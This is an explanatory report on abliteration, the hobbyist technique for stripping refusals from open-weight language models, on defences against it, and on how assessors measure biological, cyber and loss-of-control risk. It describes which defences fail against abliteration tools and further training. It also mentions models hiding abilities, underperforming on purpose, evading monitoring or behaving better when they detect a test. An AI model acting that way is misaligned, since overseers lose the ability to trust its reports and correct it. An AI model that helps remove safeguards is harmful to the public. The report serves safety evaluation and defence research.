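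A detector does little to protect local models because the user can switch it off. Safety training is built into the weights, so Jiang and colleagues' approach can protect a local model from jailbreaks until somebody alters the weights.

### From research to hobbyist tool and back

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a small part of a model's internal activity. Hobbyists turned this finding into abliteration tools, according to *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026).

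Researchers now use one of those tools to test their defences. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) attacked protected versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with a standard research version of abliteration and with Weidmann's automated tool. They ran the automated tool 200 times on each model and kept the worst result. The first two columns of figures give compliance rates after each attack, and the last shows how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model answered before any attack.

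| Defence | Research version | Weidmann's tool | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1% | 24% | 96% |
| RepBend | 5% | 1% | 98% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 85% | 60% |
| LAT | 7% | 82% | 21% |
| Decoys | 2% | 18% | 92% |

The decoys are Muhamed and colleagues' own defence, and the other four are earlier ones that retrain the model. All five look strong against the research version of the attack, but two of them, ReFAT and LAT, gave hardly any protection against the hobbyist tool. Weidmann built the tool to remove refusals and has no wish to strengthen them, but it served as a good red-team test by exposing a weakness that the usual academic test had missed.

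This kind of feedback is slow. The tool appeared in November 2025, and Muhamed and colleagues published their results in September 2026. By then, people had used the tool to make hundreds of uncensored models.

### Three ways to protect the refusal signal

Abliteration only works if it locates the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Researchers have tried to prevent this by spreading the signal out, disguising it or diverting the search from it.

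In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues changed how models word their refusals. Most refusals are short and similar, which they thought might concentrate the refusal signal in one place. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each gives a neutral overview of the subject, then refuses and explains why. They trained three small models on these and on 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

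After abliteration, the three protected models still refused between 91 and 97 per cent of harmful requests, while the unprotected versions refused between 13.6 and 21 per cent. The protective training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only about one percentage point, but abliteration then damaged the protected models more than the unprotected ones. The smallest protected model lost another five points on the test and wrote noticeably less fluent text. This may help the defence, since fewer people will want an uncensored copy that works badly.

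One disadvantage is that a user who gets a needless refusal now has to read a longer one. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured coherence, knowledge, fluency and refusal of harmful requests, but not needless refusal. They also tested only one form of abliteration, on models with at most seven billion parameters.

Truong, an independent researcher, disguises the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. The method replaces this activity with random stand-ins, called aliases, and adjusts later parts of the model to treat the aliases as the original activity. It changes the weights once and needs no further training.

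The effect varied a lot between the two models in the study. Truong measured refusal with a score that can be negative, so the results aren't percentages. After abliteration, the protected Llama 3 8B scored 7.85, which is 2.16 points higher than the unprotected version. Abliteration lowered the unprotected model's score by 4.3 points and the protected model's by 2.4, so the aliases prevented a little less than half of the loss.

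On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the aliases raised the score after abliteration from −16.01 to −1.31. The original model had scored 7.12 before abliteration, so the edit still removed much of the refusal behaviour. The aliases also reduced Gemma's score on a mathematics test from 56 to 34 per cent, a loss few developers would accept for a partial defence. Llama lost little more than a point on the same test.

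Muhamed and colleagues leave the real signal in place and add a stronger decoy signal that appears when the model receives a harmful request. Abliteration then tends to remove the decoy. One run of the method takes about two minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with one to 15 hours for the retraining defences. Finding good settings for a particular model takes several runs, but this still requires little computing time.

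Decoys kept compliance below 10 per cent after the research version of abliteration on all six model families in the main comparison. They were much less effective against an attacker who adapted to the defence over several rounds. In that test, compliance on Llama 3 8B reached 65 per cent with decoys and 58 per cent with the best of the earlier defences. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would do no further training and had no copy of the unprotected model.

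Decoys made Llama 3 slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. To correct this, Muhamed and colleagues used a weight edit related to abliteration that targets only needless refusals. The share of harmless requests it answered rose from 92 to 99 per cent. Its resistance to the research version of abliteration improved slightly, but its compliance after use of the hobbyist tool rose from 18 to 22 per cent. If this works on larger models, developers could reduce the over-refusal that hobbyists complain about while keeping most of the refusals that matter.

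### A wider comparison

Each of these teams chose its own models, attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. The broadest test so far is in *INSEP* (2026), by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan. They tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, one of them with Weidmann's tool, and the fifth acts through the model's input text. The researchers trained each defence three times on each model because results can vary between runs.

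For their own defence, INSEP, the researchers train the model to keep refusing and answering as it did before, but with a refusal signal that no longer stands out from the rest of its internal activity. They add a small set of trained weights and leave the original weights unchanged.

Brugere and colleagues also changed how they scored a defence. A classifier that checks only for harmful answers gives a perfect score to a model that writes gibberish or refuses everything. They therefore multiplied three numbers between 0 and 1. The first is 1 minus the average harm score. The second is the lowest of three measures: how often the model writes coherently, how often it answers the question and how often it avoids over-refusal. The third is the share of the original model's general knowledge that it keeps.

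On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, refusal aliases had a slightly lower harm score than INSEP, at 0.06 against 0.08, and would have ranked first on harm alone. But the model with aliases answered the question only 53 per cent of the time and lost about 15 per cent of its knowledge score. Its overall score was 0.42, compared with 0.86 for INSEP and 0.47 for the model with no defence.

| Defence | Designed against abliteration | Average score | Models on which it did worse than no defence |
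|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | yes | 0.80 | 0 of 8 |
| Representation Rerouting | no | 0.56 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | yes | 0.56 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | no | 0.52 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | no | 0.47 | 3 of 8 |
| No defence | | 0.47 | |
| ReFAT | yes | 0.39 | 5 of 8 |
| Refusal aliases | yes | 0.38 | 4 of 7 |

The comparison considerably weakens the case for aliases. Truong had already reported serious drawbacks on Gemma, and Brugere and colleagues found drawbacks on other models too. The aliases did help on three of the seven models, including the largest Qwen model, but a developer would have to test them on its own model first.

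The results for ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing even when its usual refusal signal is missing, are harder to interpret. On Qwen3-8B, Muhamed and colleagues found that ReFAT reduced compliance after the research version of abliteration from 91 to 8 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues found that it reduced the harm score after a similar attack only from 0.80 to 0.73. The first team tried several settings for each model, while the second used the published defaults. Even in the first team's tests, compliance stayed above 50 per cent on two of the six models. ReFAT's effectiveness evidently depends on the model and on how it is set up.

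Brugere and colleagues didn't test extended refusals, and decoys came out after they had run their tests. Their results therefore don't contradict the refusal rates above 90 per cent that Abu Shairah and colleagues reported. But two of the six published defences in the comparison did worse on average than using no defence, so a good result against one attack on three small models isn't enough for a developer to rely on.

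The same caution applies to INSEP, since its developers designed the test that it won. They had chosen its default settings after trying alternatives, whereas the other defences used settings chosen for other models. To check whether this affected the result, they searched for better settings for most of the other defences on Qwen2.5-7B, an idea they took from Weidmann's tool. This raised some scores by up to 0.32. The best competitor reached 0.76, still below the 0.78 that INSEP scored against the attack it handled worst.

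INSEP also hasn't been tested against an attacker who adapts to it, and the attack prompts largely overlapped with its training prompts. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, even the best defences failed more than half the time against an adaptive attacker, and nobody yet knows whether INSEP would do better.

Further training is a bigger gap, which Brugere and colleagues treat as a separate threat and didn't test. Lin and colleagues had found that it removed refusals at least as well as abliteration did, so someone who can't abliterate a protected model could train it instead. Training takes more work and money, which would probably discourage many makers, but one skilled maker can still supply everyone else.

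### Protected releases and older copies

It isn't clear whether any major developer has built one of these defences into a model it released. Brugere and colleagues are not publishing their protected models. Public versions of Llama 3 8B with some of the earlier defences exist, and Muhamed and colleagues used six of them in their tests. But people can still download Meta's original, and someone who wants an uncensored model will start from that.

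Truong therefore says that developers need to apply aliases before they first release the weights. The other defences also need to be applied before release, because none of them works against someone who has an unprotected copy of the same model. Protecting only the finished model would not be enough for the many developers who also release a version from before safety training, as Meta did with the Llama 2 model that Jiang and colleagues trained. That version has few refusals to remove, so people could use it instead.

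Some models may be harder to alter even without a special defence, as Sokhansanj suspected of Microsoft's Phi. Brugere and colleagues' results give this idea limited support, though Phi-4 still seems far from immune. With no defence, it scored 0.62 after the attacks, above the eight-model average of 0.47 but below a small Gemma model's 0.66. These scores combine harm with answer quality, so they don't show exactly how much of the models' refusal behaviour remained.

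If a developer protected its next release, the older weights wouldn't change, because the protection is part of the new file. The benefit would grow as users moved to newer models and the old ones fell behind, but a scammer who only needs fluent emails can keep using an old model indefinitely. A protected release would help most with harmful tasks that older models can't do, unless the developer had already kept the necessary knowledge out of the training data.

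## What hobbyist tests miss about catastrophic risk

Refusals matter most when a model could help someone do serious harm, but hobbyists' tests seldom show whether it could. Hobbyists usually record how often a model refuses, how much general ability it loses when altered, how well it writes, and whether it avoids politically sensitive subjects. People who assess catastrophic risk need to know whether a model's answers are correct, whether they let someone do more than existing tools would, and whether the model can finish a long task without a person correcting it.

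### Tests that any reader can judge

Hobbyists mostly test things they can judge by reading. They can check a Chinese model's answer about Taiwan against an encyclopedia, and they can reasonably judge a horror story by their own taste, but checking an answer about a toxin takes an expert.

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* is one of the more thorough community comparisons. It measures how often altered copies of a Gemma model comply with 400 harmful requests, as judged by another language model, and how much their scores drop on 13 tests of general ability. It doesn't include an expert check of whether the answers to the harmful requests are accurate.

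Developers have often relied on refusals too. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that harm estimates for recent open-weight releases were based on how often the released model refused unsafe requests. They considered this a flaw because a determined attacker would alter the model first. Casper and colleagues add that if nobody tests altered versions, developers have an incentive to use superficial safeguards that do well on the usual tests.

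The table compares what assessors measure for each kind of risk with the closest thing that hobbyists test.

| Risk | What assessors measure | Closest hobbyist test | What the hobbyist test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | accuracy compared with experts, and what novices achieve with and without a model | share of harmful requests answered | whether the answers are right, and whether they add anything |
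| Cyber | how much of an attack a model can complete | requests for malicious code | whether the code works |
| Loss of control | behaviour under pressure, and when the model can't tell that it is in a test | attempts to break a character | whether the model hides abilities or evades oversight |

Assessors often have to test harmless substitutes for the danger itself, so their results also need careful interpretation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent AI model, includes scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions, but the model's developer warns that a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model could help anyone make a chemical weapon.

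### What a compliance rate leaves out

Suppose someone sends 1,000 harmful requests to an unmodified model and the same number to an uncensored one. At the average compliance rates Sokhansanj found, 19.2 and 80.0 per cent, the unmodified model would give 192 answers and the uncensored one 800. Suppose also that an expert could tell which answers were accurate and complete enough to use. The shares of usable answers in this table are invented.

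| Usable share (invented) | Unmodified model | Uncensored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 answers | 8 answers | about 6 |
| 30% | about 58 answers | 240 answers | about 182 |

A refusal test would give the same result in both rows because it counts only the 192 and the 800. The uncensored model gives about four times as many usable answers in each row, but that means six extra answers in one and 182 in the other, which could pose very different dangers.

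The share of usable answers could also differ between the two models. If 30 per cent of the unmodified model's answers were usable but only 7.2 per cent of the uncensored model's, each would give about 58 usable answers, and the alteration would have added only unusable ones. This could happen if the alteration damaged the model, or if the unmodified model had mostly been refusing questions it couldn't answer well.

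Estimating what share of a model's answers are usable takes a lot of expert time, especially when the share is low. If 1 per cent were usable, an expert who checked 100 answers at random would still have about a 37 per cent chance of finding no usable ones.

The number of usable answers an uncensored model gives doesn't measure how much danger it adds. Suppose it gives 240, and a search engine would have supplied 230 of them. The model has then contributed only ten. The requests also differ in seriousness, so one good answer about a pathogen could matter more than hundreds about petty fraud.

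### Testing the worst version of a model

Wallace and colleagues assumed that gpt-oss-120b's refusals would fail. They imagined an attacker who understood AI training and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero while its score on a general science test held up.

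A typical hobbyist test would have ended there. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared its results with those of human experts and other models. They did not release the altered versions.

One biology test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model beat the expert score of about 20 per cent. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, however, the altered model stayed below the expert benchmark of 54 per cent. The altered model hardly ever refused, so counting refusals would not have shown that it beat the experts on one test but not the other.

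OpenAI also wanted to know how much the release would add to what people could already get. The altered model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time, on every biology test in the main set except one, where it led by a single point. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for "High" risk. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

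Less reassuringly, even the unaltered gpt-oss did clearly better than the rival open-weight models on a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Experts wrote the questions based on protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. Such practical knowledge is hard to look up, so it may be what a novice most needs.

Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, so those models could be made more capable than their scores suggest. If so, gpt-oss added even less. But they acknowledge that when each release is judged against the models already available, a series of small improvements could eventually make a dangerous model available to everyone.

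The cybersecurity results show another limit of refusal tests. The original gpt-oss never refused the exercises, so training it to stop refusing did not improve its results, and training it specifically for hacking improved them only slightly. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using software tools.

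OpenAI was assessing its own product, but SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped it run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model they know of whose developer reported results from this kind of harmful retraining before release.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

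Making a model willing to answer questions about a subject won't make it an expert if it learned little about that subject in training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether developers could use this to protect open-weight models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

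A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the other version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas people had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred. This result is important because JPMorgan's comparison of defences left out further training as an attack.

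In the example with 1,000 requests, filtering would lower the share of usable answers to biology questions without changing the compliance rate. If someone altered a filtered model so that it answered 80 per cent of harmful requests, a refusal test would make it look as dangerous as an unfiltered one. A hobbyist could honestly report that the safeguards were gone when the most important one, the filtering, was still working.

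O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest answer would get 46 per cent of the public test right, against 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore prepared harder versions, one of which left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. These still tested only facts related to biological threats. The models they studied were also small and had no training as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

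Filtering didn't help when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard did help, but no combination of safeguards worked when the model received both the passage and further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the passage can read it without a model. A novice might still need help understanding it or knowing what to search for. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of whether a large model without expert knowledge is worse at finding such material.

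OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It trained the model on only about half of several biology-related datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. This may be because half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from, but it's hard to be sure because the two studies used such different models and methods.

Casper and colleagues think that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for simple tendencies such as toxicity. They are less sure about hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also consider filtering more robust than trying to make a finished model forget something, but their *International AI Safety Report* calls methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "immature" overall.

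### From written answers to laboratory work

An accurate answer is dangerous only if someone can use it. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it at a harmful task or a safe substitute for one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally screen requests.

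The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6 per cent).

So few people succeeded that the trial can't show whether the models made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

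Other results suggest a modest benefit. The people with models got further at almost every stage, and 69 per cent of them kept cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of those without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean they hindered people) to 2.62.

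The trial may overstate what a real novice could do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It may also understate what current models can do, since the models tested are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested only closed models, so the trial doesn't directly measure what someone could do with a local one.

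The participants' difficulties show why a model's compliance can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think that novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

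Models made a much bigger difference on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because someone can know what to do in a laboratory and still be unable to do it by hand. But a hobbyist who reads a model's answer on a screen sees the kind of performance Zhang measured, and could easily overestimate how much the model would help in a laboratory.

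Nearly 90 per cent of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help, so a more practised user might get more out of the same model.

The result of an uplift study also depends on what the researchers compare the model with. Hong and colleagues used the internet as the baseline, while the trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* compared Beam with a similar open-weight model and found no gain. In an invented example, 5 per cent of novices succeed with the internet, and 15 per cent succeed with either an existing open-weight model or a new one. The new model's developer could truthfully report no uplift over the existing model, even though both models tripled the success rate.

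### Cyberattacks with many steps

A cyberattack usually takes many steps, and a mistake at any one of them can stop it. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps and couldn't retry, it would complete the whole attack about 19 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, that would fall to about 3 per cent. A model's willingness to write a piece of malicious code therefore shows very little about whether it can carry out an attack.

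The UK government's AI Security Institute tests both short tasks and long attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months before.

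The longer test simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did worse on the network attack than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking, so its gap on long attacks is probably more than seven months.

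The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. But AISI warns that this gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large improvements that two closed models made in April 2026.

In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to become public. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, it never reached the most serious outcome, running any code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

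These tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The simulated network had a deliberate route to success, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That is a much narrower claim than saying it could break into any company.

Refusal counts would have revealed almost none of these differences. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely affected AISI's tests. An uncensored copy of any of them might answer more requests that are openly criminal, but it wouldn't necessarily get further through the network.

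### Behaviour under pressure

Assessors of loss-of-control risk want to know whether a model would act against the wishes of the people running it, for example by hiding its abilities or evading monitoring. They can test this by giving the model a goal that conflicts with its instructions and observing what it does. The scenario has to look real, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

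Roleplay users put models under pressure too, sometimes for much longer than a formal test would. They can spot a character who forgets the past or suddenly becomes polite, because the fault is visible in the text. But a model that deliberately did badly at a task would probably look like a weak model, and most users would choose another. Removing its refusals wouldn't show whether the poor performance was deliberate, because a model can agree to do something and still do it badly on purpose.

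The assessments of open-weight models described here don't fill this gap. AISI tested whether models could carry out attacks on request, but not whether they would do things nobody had asked for. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, which could make loss of control more likely, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level of ability.

### What hobbyists can contribute

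Few hobbyists could do the biological work safely or legally. Hong and colleagues needed a secure laboratory, approval from an ethics board, and safety training for every participant. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results before authorising publication. OpenAI needed 12 experts with doctorates just to measure human performance on one of its biology tests. A hobbyist who tried to check a dangerous answer at home could hurt someone or commit a crime. The absence of hobbyist reports about such dangers is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

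These obstacles are smaller in cybersecurity. Software exercises don't require a laboratory, and some members of these communities are skilled programmers. The browser test that UK AISI and CAISI used is public. Tests can also be inexpensive. AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at the developer's prices. Hobbyists could use public exercises to check whether an uncensored copy is better at hacking than the original, which would be more informative than counting refusals again.

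Hobbyists' uncensored models have already helped to justify a stricter test of gpt-oss before its release, although their makers had set out to do something else. Wallace and colleagues cite several of these models, including an abliterated copy on Hugging Face, as evidence that attackers might remove the refusals from gpt-oss. They also cite academic research showing that this is possible, so they would probably have made the same assumption anyway, but the public models show that people actually remove refusals and share the results.

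Communities could also help assessors measure what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and may have underestimated gpt-oss. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't adjust its set-up to get the best out of them. Hobbyists spend a lot of time on such adjustments and often publish them. Their bug reports would also help, because an assessor who runs a model with a faulty chat template will get worse results than a user who has corrected it. Assessors could repeat their tests a few months after a release with the best set-up the community has found, although by then nobody could recall the model if the first estimate had been too low.
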